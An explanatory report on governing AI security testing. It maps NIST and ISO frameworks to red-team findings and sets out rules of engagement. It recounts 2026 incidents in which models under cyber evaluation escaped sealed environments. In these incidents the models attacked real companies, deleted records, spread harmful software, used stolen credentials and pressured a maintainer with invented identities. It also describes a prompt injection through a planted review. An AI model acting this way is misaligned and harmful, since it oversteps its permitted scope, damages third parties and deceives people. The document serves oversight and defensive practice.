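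The Profile comes closest to setting thresholds under Govern 1.3, where NIST suggests that organisations set minimum criteria for performance or assurance, use them in deciding whether to deploy, and plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The organisation still chooses the numbers, but choosing them early has some value, because a committee that has written "no more than one leak in 1,000 conversations" before the test will find it awkward to accept five in 1,000 afterwards. The Profile's suggestions are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes them binding, although some compliance guides present them as requirements.

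### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management cycle

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, takes a different approach. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. Its structure is the same as that of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Adoption is voluntary here too, but a company that wants a certificate has to satisfy an outside auditor that it meets the requirements. The requirements follow a cycle known as plan-do-check-act:

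1. **Plan.** Top management sets a policy for AI and assigns roles and authority. The organisation assesses its risks and chooses controls. For a testing programme, this is where it decides which systems to test, what kinds of attacker to imitate and who may approve a test.
2. **Do.** The organisation operates the controls and keeps records. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. The red team does its testing at this stage.
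3. **Check.** The organisation measures whether its arrangements work. Internal auditors, whom it must choose so as to keep the audit impartial, examine whether it follows the standard and its own rules. Top management then reviews the results.
4. **Act.** When someone finds a breach of a requirement, the organisation corrects it, looks for the cause, finds out whether the same problem exists elsewhere and later reviews whether the correction worked.

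A red team's work doesn't belong under Check, because the team checks the product, while the Check stage covers the whole management system, including the red team. An internal auditor who reviews the team looks at whether it tested the systems in the plan, had permission, and got its findings to the people who were supposed to receive them. She doesn't try to fool the refund agent herself.

The cycle provides for the repeated testing that Srivastava and colleagues want, but variable attack success rates make the results harder to audit. If an auditor repeats the attack on the returns form and gets 11% instead of 14%, the difference does not prove that anyone falsified the results. Srivastava and colleagues suggest running the test repeatedly to get a rough benchmark. The red team should also record the model version, the settings and the number of runs, so that the auditor can at least repeat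 the test under the same conditions.

Strictly, the Act stage applies only when an organisation fails to meet a requirement, either the standard's or its own. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a maximum leak rate, so if the retailer never wrote a rule about leaks, the red team could find a leak without showing that the retailer had broken any requirement. The corrective process is therefore more effective when the organisation has set specific rules at the planning stage.

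### One finding on paper

Suppose the retailer's agent has been live for a month, and the review the risk committee asked for is due. The outside firm tests a copy of the system with invented customers. In 6 of 200 conversations, the agent shows the tester another customer's order history and home address.

The table shows one reasonable way to document the response. NIST often leaves the form of a document open, and neither framework prescribes these signatories, so the retailer chose them itself.

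| Item | Document | Who signs | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Review schedule, with early review after a serious finding | Chair of the risk committee | Whether the review took place on time |
| Govern 2.1 | Responsibility chart | Security chief | Whether the people on it can describe their own duties |
| Govern 2.2 | Training records, including the outside firm's | Test lead | Whether each tester's training came before the test |
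| Govern 2.3 | Decision to continue, restrict or withdraw the agent | Chair of the risk committee | Whether the decision came before the agent returned to service |
| Govern 4.3 | Report of the finding, and a log of any real incident | Test lead | How many hours passed before the system owner knew |
| Govern 6.1 | Contracts with the model developer and the testing firm | Security chief and each supplier | Whether they cover permission to test and the handling of records |
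| Govern 6.2 | Plan for running customer service without the agent | System owner | When staff last rehearsed it |
| Measure 1.3 | Statement of who assessed the agent and their ties to it | Risk office | Who pays the assessors and renews their contract |
| Measure 2.7 | Test report and retest report | Outside firm's lead tester | Whether the attack fails when the auditor repeats it |
| Measure 2.13 | Review of the test method | Risk office | A sample of conversations that the scorer passed |
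| ISO/IEC 42001, corrective action | Record of the cause, the repair and its later review | System owner | Whether anyone looked for the same flaw in other products |

The paperwork should not delay the response. Manage 2.4 calls for someone to be responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, so the head of customer service turns off the agent's order lookup the same afternoon. Her engineers then search the live logs. The test exposed only invented people's details, but if the logs show that the agent has also revealed a real customer's address, the company has an incident as well as a finding. Manage 4.3 then calls for the company to inform those affected, and legal duties may also apply.

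The engineers repair the lookup tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever the agent requests, and the firm retests it. The risk committee then considers again whether deployment should proceed, the question NIST poses under Manage 1.1.

An auditor will learn more by following this one finding from start to finish than by checking that each document exists. The dates are especially useful. If the chair signed the decision on Thursday but the agent had been back in service since Tuesday, somebody else made it. Even if every document is in order, the auditor may have no basis for judging whether six leaks in 200 conversations was too many, because that depends on a tolerance the retailer set for itself.

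### Do voluntary frameworks work?

The main objection to frameworks of this kind is that no one has to adopt them, and a company that does can set its own thresholds and then report that it has met them. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes Measure as a function that "urges companies to build and deploy carefully", which a company can ignore. Measure 2.6 is firmer than most items because it calls for evidence that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, but a company with a high risk tolerance can meet it easily.

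The frameworks may also reward paperwork. Ten of the thirteen items under Measure 2 call for documentation. Writing a document is cheaper than repairing a product and easier for an auditor to confirm. A firm under pressure could produce all eleven documents in the table and change very little about how it tests. Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system and doesn't certify that a particular agent is safe.

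NIST argues for flexibility because organisations differ, and the argument is convincing when it comes to size. The Playbook concedes that three separate lines of defence may be impractical for a small organisation. It offers "effective challenge" as an alternative, in which experts question important decisions and have enough authority to change a design. A company of six people can do this even though it can't staff an internal audit department.

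Policy on attack success rates should also be flexible. A shoe shop could tolerate leaking order numbers at a rate that would be unacceptable for a clinic's patient records. The measured rate also depends heavily on who does the testing, so a fixed pass mark would give companies a reason to hire weak testers.

The frameworks' lack of procedural limits is harder to explain. NIST could propose a maximum time for a serious finding to reach an executive, or a deadline for either repairing a flaw or accepting the risk in writing. It could also say that someone must be able to stop a test at any hour. Organisations as different as a shoe shop and a clinic could follow such rules, and an auditor could check them without judging the product. Until a framework includes these rules, a board can add them to its own policy.

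Voluntary guidance can also gain force when outsiders adopt it as a standard. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that a related NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. The same could happen to the AI RMF. A company that had ignored it might then have to explain why, and a court or customer would have little to examine besides the documents.

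NIST published the framework without establishing whether it reduces harm. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), the agency deferred evaluations to future work and encouraged users to assess for themselves whether the framework had helped. It listed benefits it expected them to see, including better decisions about deployment and clearer accountability, but had not measured any of them. NIST also points to examples of organisations using the framework, which are evidence of adoption but not of effect. A useful study would follow companies before and after adoption and record how long serious findings stay open and how many reappear on retest. Comparing adopters with other companies would probably overstate the framework's benefits, because well-run companies are more likely to adopt it.

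## How AI security testing fits into established cybersecurity frameworks

Security teams were attacking their own systems, reporting the flaws and debating who should accept the remaining risk long before anyone tested AI systems this way. Most large companies already follow a cybersecurity framework and have staff, budget and auditors for it, all of which an AI testing programme can use. Parts of these older frameworks are also stricter than the AI RMF, particularly about who formally accepts a risk. But they were designed for ordinary software, and some AI findings don't fit them.

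### The Cybersecurity Framework and its Govern function

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk. Version 2.0, from February 2024, has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Like the AI RMF, it lists outcomes and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. It has 106 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, and 31 of them are in Govern, the function NIST added in version 2.0.

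The draft NIST guide *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) describes the purpose of Govern as keeping risk management in line with the organisation's strategy and securing oversight and resources from senior leaders. Under the guide, teams record their risks in registers, which feed into one risk profile for the whole enterprise. At the retailer, the refund agent's remaining weakness would appear in the same profile as shoplifting and warehouse fires, so the board could compare them.

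Four parts of the CSF bear directly on testing:

- *Roles and authorities (GV.RR).* Under GV.RR-01, leadership is "responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk". GV.RR-02 calls for roles and authorities that people understand and the organisation enforces, while the AI RMF asks only for clear documentation. If a product manager launches an agent without the risk committee's approval, the retailer has to do something about it.
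- *Oversight (GV.OV).* Leaders review the results of risk management and adjust the strategy. If most of a year's serious findings come from agents that can spend money, the retailer should probably test those agents more and its search box less.
- *Supply chain (GV.SC).* The organisation puts security requirements into contracts, monitors suppliers, includes them in incident planning and plans for the end of the contract. A testing firm that has finished its work may still have the attack that produced the £400 refunds.
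- *Improvements from tests (ID.IM-02).* This subcategory belongs to Identify. The organisation finds improvements through security tests and exercises, including joint ones with suppliers. A retailer that ran ten tests and learned nothing from them would fall short.

The supply chain category of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (GV.SC) applies to suppliers of any kind, so it covers the risk from a testing contractor's badly isolated network. Govern 6.2 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework leaves this risk out because it addresses only failures and incidents in third-party data or AI systems.

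The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) both have a function called Govern, but they cover different risks. The CSF covers cybersecurity risk in all of an organisation's systems, whether or not they use AI. The AI RMF covers only AI, but it includes harms unrelated to security, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. An attack on a payroll database falls under only the CSF, the hiring tool under only the AI RMF, and a hijacked AI refund agent under both. If a company leaves all of this to its security chief, there may be nobody responsible for problems like the hiring tool.

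The CSF is also mainly a guide for organisations defending themselves. None of its 31 Govern subcategories directly addresses harm that an organisation's own security tests cause to outsiders. The closest is GV.OC-03, on legal and contractual requirements, since breaking into a stranger's server is usually illegal. A developer could protect its own network very well under the CSF and still let a model under test get into an unrelated business's systems.

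### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST is adapting the CSF to AI in a document known as the Cyber AI Profile, or NIST IR 8596. It is a "community profile", the term NIST uses for an application of the CSF to interests that several organisations share. Earlier ones cover manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. In the preliminary draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three focus areas:

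- *Secure* means protecting the organisation's own AI systems, such as the refund agent.
- *Defend* means using AI for cyber defence, for example to sort through security alerts.
- *Thwart* means preparing for attackers who use AI.

A capability evaluation doesn't fit well into any of the three focus areas of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which are Secure, Defend and Thwart. A developer that measures how well its new model can hack is not yet securing a product or defending a network, and Thwart covers attacks by other people.

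Each subcategory gets a priority rating in each area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". Organisations should normally deal with the 1s first. Megas and colleagues stress that a 3 does not mean low priority, and they describe the ratings as subjective. These are the ones most relevant to a testing programme:

| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart | What the draft adds for AI |
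|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-01, accountable leadership | 3 | 1 | 2 | Identify the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defence |
| GV.RR-02, roles and authorities | 3 | 1 | 2 | Make a human responsible for an AI system's actions |
| GV.OV-03, review of performance | 3 | 2 | 3 | Measure how often people override AI defence tools |
| GV.SC-07, supplier risk | 1 | 1 | 3 | Monitor suppliers' models and data continuously |
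| GV.SC-08, suppliers in incident plans | 2 | 3 | 2 | Include suppliers of models and data in plans for AI incidents |
| ID.RA-01, identifying vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | Track new kinds, such as inputs designed to fool a model |
| ID.IM-02, improvements from tests | 3 | 3 | 2 | Learn from AI red teaming; consider AI-assisted testing tools |

Red teaming is one of the main ways to find vulnerabilities, so it is odd that identifying vulnerabilities is rated urgent in all three areas while learning from tests is rated only foundational in two of them. Megas and colleagues probably rated learning from tests lower because they think AI changes it very little. Beside ID.IM-02, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A red-team manager who wants a bigger budget may have trouble explaining this to a finance director who sees only the rating of 3.

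The draft's most useful addition on governance is to GV.RR-02, because it means organisations cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. The draft is weaker on the dangers of testing, since its Govern and Identify tables present tests as a source of improvements and barely cover the damage a test could do. The closest they come is a warning under ID.RA-03 that systems built on language models can act autonomously and sometimes run code, and that organisations should consider this alongside other threats.

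The Profile is still unfinished. Public comment on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST received more than 1,400 comments, many from people who found the ratings unclear. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for a working session in April, NIST preferred to drop the ratings. It reasoned that priorities differ between sectors, that the ratings could conflict with those in other profiles and would soon go out of date, and that a low rating could make it harder to justify spending on something an organisation badly needs. NIST also considered replacing the ratings with a scale of how much AI changes each task, which would have made the 3s for ID.IM-02 easier to understand.

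*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, August 2026) lists governance challenges and the Profile's stability over time among the main themes of a January meeting. NIST had planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offers the 2025 text. The page's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. NIST has not altered its earlier documents, so readers may need to search for the Profile under both names.

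### Older controls that an AI programme can reuse

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) describes security outcomes, and NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of specific safeguards, called controls, for achieving them. US federal agencies must use SP 800-53 for most of their systems, and many private companies borrow from it. Some controls require the organisation to set its own values, such as how often to run a test. The organisation can still choose a poor interval, but once it has set one, an auditor can check whether it tests that often.

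Three of the controls matter most for testing:

- *CA-2, control assessments.* The organisation picks suitable assessors and writes a plan of what they will examine, which a senior official or a delegate approves before they start. An enhancement, CA-2(1), calls for independent assessors, and NIST includes it in its standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.
- *CA-8, penetration testing.* An enhancement, CA-8(2), adds red-team exercises that follow agreed rules of engagement. NIST's standard sets include penetration testing only for high-impact systems and don't include red-team exercises at any level, so an organisation has to decide for itself that it wants them.
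- *CA-6, authorisation.* Before a system goes into operation, a senior official has to authorise it and explicitly accept the risk, including the risk to individuals and to other organisations. In the US government this person must be a federal employee, so an agency can't leave the decision to a contractor.

CA-6 is probably the most valuable of these for an AI programme because it requires one person to sign the authorisation, which Govern 2.3 of the AI RMF does not. A developer could apply it to evaluations by treating its test environment as a system that needs its own authorisation. A named official would have to see evidence that a cyber range was closed off, and sign the authorisation, before a model ran there with its safeguards off. If a contractor owned the range, it would have to give the official the same evidence. A change to the network should trigger a new authorisation decision.

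The Profile may not lead a company to CA-6. Beside ID.IM-02, Megas and colleagues reproduce NIST's list of related SP 800-53 controls, which includes CA-2 and CA-8 but not CA-6. The omission makes sense because the subcategory is about learning from tests. But a company that built its testing programme from the list could end up with good testers and nobody assigned to accept the risk.

Companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management, already have processes that they can also use to oversee AI security testing. Internal auditors check the company's arrangements at planned intervals (clause 9.2). Top management reviews the audit results, the risk assessment and the progress of planned fixes (clause 9.3). Each risk has an owner, who must approve the plan for treating it and accept any remaining risk. Because ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management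 standard, has the same structure, a company can audit AI and information security together, provided that the auditors know enough about AI to ask how many times the testers ran an attack.

Control 8.34 in the standard's annex protects systems during audit tests. Testers and managers must plan and agree on any test of an operational system beforehand, so that a scan doesn't crash a retailer's tills, for example. Read literally, the control offers little protection during a capability evaluation, because the model attacks a simulated network. The developer should therefore apply it to every system the test could reach by accident, no matter who owns it.

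### NIST's unfinished AI overlays

NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-53 for AI through *overlays*, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. It released a concept paper for these overlays in August 2025, and the project now has five proposed use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

NIST aimed to issue the first public draft of its AI control overlays early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI as a discussion draft (NIST, 2026). The outline is still the newest document on the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page's last update, on 20 October 2026, only announced a new project name, which changed the abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS.

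Predictive AI means systems such as those that flag suspicious card payments. There is no overlay yet, even in outline, for the retailer's agent or for a frontier model in a cyber range. For developers, NIST (2025) suggested mapping SP 800-53 to its guidance on secure development and misuse, but only if resources became available. For now, a testing programme has to adapt the SP 800-53 controls itself.

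### One finding through both sets of frameworks

Suppose the retailer's agent also reads customer reviews to answer questions about products. The outside firm plants a review containing a hidden instruction. In 4 of 200 conversations, the agent then tells the tester that a recalled electric heater is safe to use.

| Stage | AI frameworks | Cybersecurity frameworks | What has no cyber equivalent |
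|---|---|---|---|
| Record the finding | Measure 2.7 | ID.RA-01; CA-8 | Nothing |
| Estimate how often it happens | Map 5.1 | ID.RA-04 | A result that is a probability: the same attack works in about 2% of attempts |
| Judge the harm | Map 5.1; Measure 2.6 | ID.RA-04 and ID.RA-05 | Harm to a person: a house fire while every computer runs normally |
| Repair it | Manage 1.3 | SI-2, flaw remediation; CA-5, plan for open weaknesses | A flaw without a patch: the model still follows instructions in text it reads |
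| Accept what is left | Govern 2.3; Manage 1.4 | CA-6; risk owner under ISO/IEC 27001 | Nothing, if the company has set a tolerable rate |
| Work with the model developer | Govern 6.1 | GV.SC-08 | Nothing |
| Learn from it | ISO/IEC 42001, corrective action | ID.IM-02; ISO/IEC 27001, corrective action | Nothing |

In cybersecurity, probability usually refers to the chance that somebody will attack. A working exploit for an unpatched server tends to work again, so a tester can often demonstrate the flaw once and confirm the repair once. An attack on an AI agent may succeed only some of the time. Suppose a planted product review makes an agent give a dangerous answer about a heater in four of 200 test runs. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If new instructions to the agent cut the rate to one in 1,000, and 500 customers then ask about the heater while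 the review is up, there is still a 39% chance that at least one of them gets the dangerous answer. A tracking system that marks flaws only as "open" or "closed" can't record this risk. It needs to include the measured rate, the number of runs and the rate the company has decided to tolerate.

The engineers can do better for this product. They make the website attach a warning to any answer about an item on the recall list, whatever the model writes. That fixes the heater problem, but another planted review could make the agent overstate how much weight a ladder will hold. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends recording the unpatchable weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. The retailer could then close the heater entry and leave the class open. NIST's draft guide to attacks on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December 2026, would give such classes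 shared names.

Cybersecurity also has a few flaws that cannot be fully patched. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* mentions Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too widespread to replace. Engineers patch the attacks they know about and add other layers of defence. Such flaws are the exception in cybersecurity but common in AI, so it is a little too strong to say that cybersecurity has "no equivalent".

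The harm is harder to fit into cybersecurity frameworks. Cybersecurity teams usually rate a flaw by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and information. An analyst could call the agent's answer about the heater a loss of integrity, because an attacker changed what the agent told customers, but the finding is serious because it could lead to a house fire. Security specialists in hospitals and factories do consider injuries, and the latest version of CVSS, a common scoring system for vulnerabilities, has an optional safety rating. Still, the retailer should have someone from product safety help rate the finding.

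Incident response has the same problem. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. The future work NIST lists includes updating SP 800-61, its incident response guide, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

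### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a September 2025 position paper by Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Attackers target the weakest part of an AI product, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, does not imitate a real attacker. Cyber red teams have decades of experience with rules of engagement, attacker profiles, disclosure and shared tools, all of which Sinha and colleagues find underdeveloped in AI. The cyber field has also already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

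Sinha and colleagues draw their main evidence from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. They compared which stages of an engagement the papers covered. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis, the exploitation of ordinary software, or the pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client agree on the terms. The cyber papers covered the stages more fully.

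The comparison is good evidence that the two groups of researchers work separately, but weaker evidence about company red teams, because research papers are a poor guide to what working teams do. An academic who publishes a new way around a model's safeguards often has no client to agree terms with. The perfect score is also unsurprising, since a paper probably counts as AI red teaming because it attacks AI. Microsoft's team, which found the outdated video component, already tests both parts of a product.

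For accountability, the missing pre-engagement stage matters most, because that is when people give permission and set limits. Sinha and colleagues would have the host organisation and the red team each take on duties:

| Subject | Host organisation | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the test | Set the scope, the attackers to imitate and the results it wants | Advise from experience, put the host's goals first and follow the agreed rules |
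| Legal protection | Protect testers who act in good faith, through bug bounties and research exemptions | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
| Disclosure | Set a policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report vulnerabilities according to the policy |
| Coordinating with others affected | Settle who does it, and keep the red team informed | Do it if responsible; otherwise consider asking about progress |

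The last row covers coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies and gives them time to respond before publishing. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a method of extracting training data from language models. OpenAI fixed the weakness after researchers reported it, but Google later released models that had it too. Better coordination might have prevented this.

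The table does not cover who may stop a test, or what the testers and the host owe third parties whose systems the test reaches. When the red team works for the host, as at Microsoft, the testers are also poorly placed to hold their employer to its responsibilities, so someone with authority over both must do it.

Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that AI should have separate disclosure centres and bug bounties. Its supporters argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

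The best argument against calling AI testing a branch of cybersecurity is that the essential judgement may have to come from another field, such as chemistry. Some testers want to know whether a chatbot makes a suicidal teenager worse, or whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon. Sinha and colleagues themselves advise cyber teams to consult psychologists, chemists and virologists on such questions.

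Capability evaluations are also difficult to fit into these frameworks. A model that is excellent at hacking has no bug to patch, so the finding doesn't belong in a vulnerability database.

The software may also be the adversary. Sinha and colleagues concede that this "differs substantially" from the usual cybersecurity threats, though they compare it to the threat from a disloyal employee. In 2025 they wrote that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, appeared to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. A year later, models under test had reached real outside systems. Opponents can reply that rules of engagement were designed for testers who sign them and fear the consequences. But the incidents support Sinha and colleagues too, because permission, isolation and live supervision are routine in cyber red teaming.

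A merger could also lead people to overlook what is new about AI. Some commenters on NIST's draft Profile complained that the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" can obscure the distinct demands of AI. Yet NIST also reports that participants have consistently urged it to build on what exists rather than create something new for AI. The phrase is right for some controls, such as NIST's example of encryption, which works the same way on a model's internal data as on any other stored file. It is less convincing for ID.IM-02, because the heater finding needed hundreds of runs and has no complete fix. NIST now prefers to write that it identified no AI-specific considerations for a cybersecurity programme, which leaves open the possibility that others may identify some.

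Sinha and colleagues argue that real attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems, and that components which are safe separately can be vulnerable in combination. This is persuasive for a product like the refund agent, where a cyber team that includes AI specialists should probably lead the test. The argument is much weaker in the case of the suicidal teenager, where there may be no attacker at all, and a psychologist should design the test and rate the results. The cyber rules on permission, isolation and disclosure should still apply to both kinds of test. A chemist who evaluates an agent with internet access can end up accessing a third party's server, just as a penetration tester can, and is less likely to have a procedure for it.

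## Permission to test: scope, limits and rules of engagement

Any testing procedure begins with the *authorisation boundary*, which is the set of systems that a test may reach and the actions it may take there. A tester with permission to read a customer database may still not be allowed to delete anything in it, and permission to go online to download a tool does not allow an agent to write to strangers.

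The people responsible for a test write this boundary into the rules of engagement, along with the arrangements for keeping to it. The boundary can include only what they have permission to attack.

### Whose permission counts

The retailer could let an outside firm attack its refund agent because the test ran on the retailer's own copy, and the model developer could agree to attacks on its model. But if the agent looks up deliveries on a courier's website, a tester might find a way from the agent into the courier's servers. Only the courier can permit that step. Without its permission, the tester is an intruder and may face legal consequences.

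Getting the owner's agreement also has a practical benefit, because the owner can then make backups before the test, tell the night staff not to call the police, and steer testers away from an old machine that might not survive. The courier can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about, and the retailer can't prepare for it because it doesn't know which of the courier's machines are fragile.

A human tester usually notices another company's name on a login page and stops to ask, but an AI agent may assume it is allowed to attack any machine it can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a model that recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was in scope because the exercise network connected to it and the name matched.

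### What the rules of engagement contain

Go back to the developer and the contractor whose test ended up in a dentist's booking system. Their rules of engagement might have read like this:

| Subject | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Targets | The 40 machines in the contractor's simulated network, listed by address. Everything else is off limits. |
| Forbidden actions | No contact with real people, no new accounts on outside services, no publishing of code. |
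| Safeguards switched off | The developer's filters against hacking, for this model version and these dates only. The developer's security chief approves. |
| Internet access | None. An engineer from the developer checks this before each batch of runs. |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys that expire when the run ends and open nothing outside the simulated network. |
| Supervision | An automated monitor that can block an action, and a named person on duty who receives its alerts. |
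| Stop conditions | Any contact with an unlisted address, any sign that a target is real, or a failure of the monitor. Whoever sees it stops the run first and reports afterwards. |
| Contacts | Names, deputies and phone numbers at both companies, including overnight. |
| Notice to third parties | The developer tells an affected outsider within 24 hours. The contractor tells its other clients about a fault in shared equipment the same day. |

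The first entry lists the targets the model may attack and rules out all others. A list of forbidden targets would be much longer and would still miss some.

The same person should decide whether testers may remove a model's safeguards and whether they may connect it to the internet. An unfiltered model is fairly safe if it stays on a sealed network, and so is one that goes online with its filters on. If different departments approve the two exceptions separately, each decision can be sensible and the company can still end up with an unfiltered model on the open internet.

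Several entries also appear in official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. It recommends that operators test their emergency shutdown procedures and that credentials be short-lived and quick for operators to revoke.

### Anthropic and Irregular: a connection nobody knew about

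Anthropic hires outside firms to build some of the tests that measure how well its Claude models can hack. One of these firms is Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for several developers. Irregular built the simulated networks for its tests, and Anthropic supplied the models, with their usual filters and monitoring turned off but their safety training intact.

Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its partner, the test machines had a live internet connection, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden data it had to retrieve. The test's boundary therefore depended on an assumption about the network that nobody had checked.

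On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for anything similar, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, in six runs:

- In four runs, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
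- In one run, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- In one run, a model broke into a company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the target was real.

Nobody noticed at the time, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its public disclosure. Each of these runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a supervisor would have had hours to step in. But Anthropic generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished.

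Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI, another client, that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment and exploited a real website. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and OpenAI followed on 4 August. The three days before Anthropic told Irregular matter because several developers used Irregular's environment. Anthropic had already halted its own tests, but Irregular couldn't protect its other clients until it knew about the fault.

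The two companies describe the cause differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular had checked the name beforehand but missed the little-known site. Anthropic reports three scenarios, only one of which had a matching name. Irregular was writing mainly about that one, which explains some of the difference, but its version makes the episode look like a problem with names, even though the name would have done no harm on a sealed network.

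Irregular also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which can involve thousands of simulations. Such a tight schedule makes it tempting to skip checks, and the client can change it. Anthropic lists several checks that might have caught the problem, such as validating every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It also says both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. When either company could do a check, the rules of engagement have to specify which one will.

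Anthropic's first review was incomplete because the AI agents it used to find the relevant records missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. All four happened in tests that the same contractor built.

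According to Anthropic's summary, the model in the January incident attacked after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that can't end its own run can't follow a stop condition, however well written. Rules of engagement for agents should therefore include a way for the agent to stop and call a person, and someone should check that it works before the test.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. Under either explanation, the companies whose systems the models entered had never given permission.

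In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones, in a major security drive that spring. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, then restarted both under new conditions. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

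METR is conducting an independent investigation. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement's first eight-week term, which can be extended, would have ended by early November, and METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. In October, three METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which did not investigate the incidents.

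### The UK AI Security Institute: a connection without rules

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner. It had also deliberately given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a real attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

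According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt for AISI's test identified the simulated networks that the agents were to attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI intended the agents to leave everything beyond the simulated networks alone. But although it allowed them to use the internet, it gave them no rules for doing so and no written instructions about the other people and machines they could reach.

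AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close, and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

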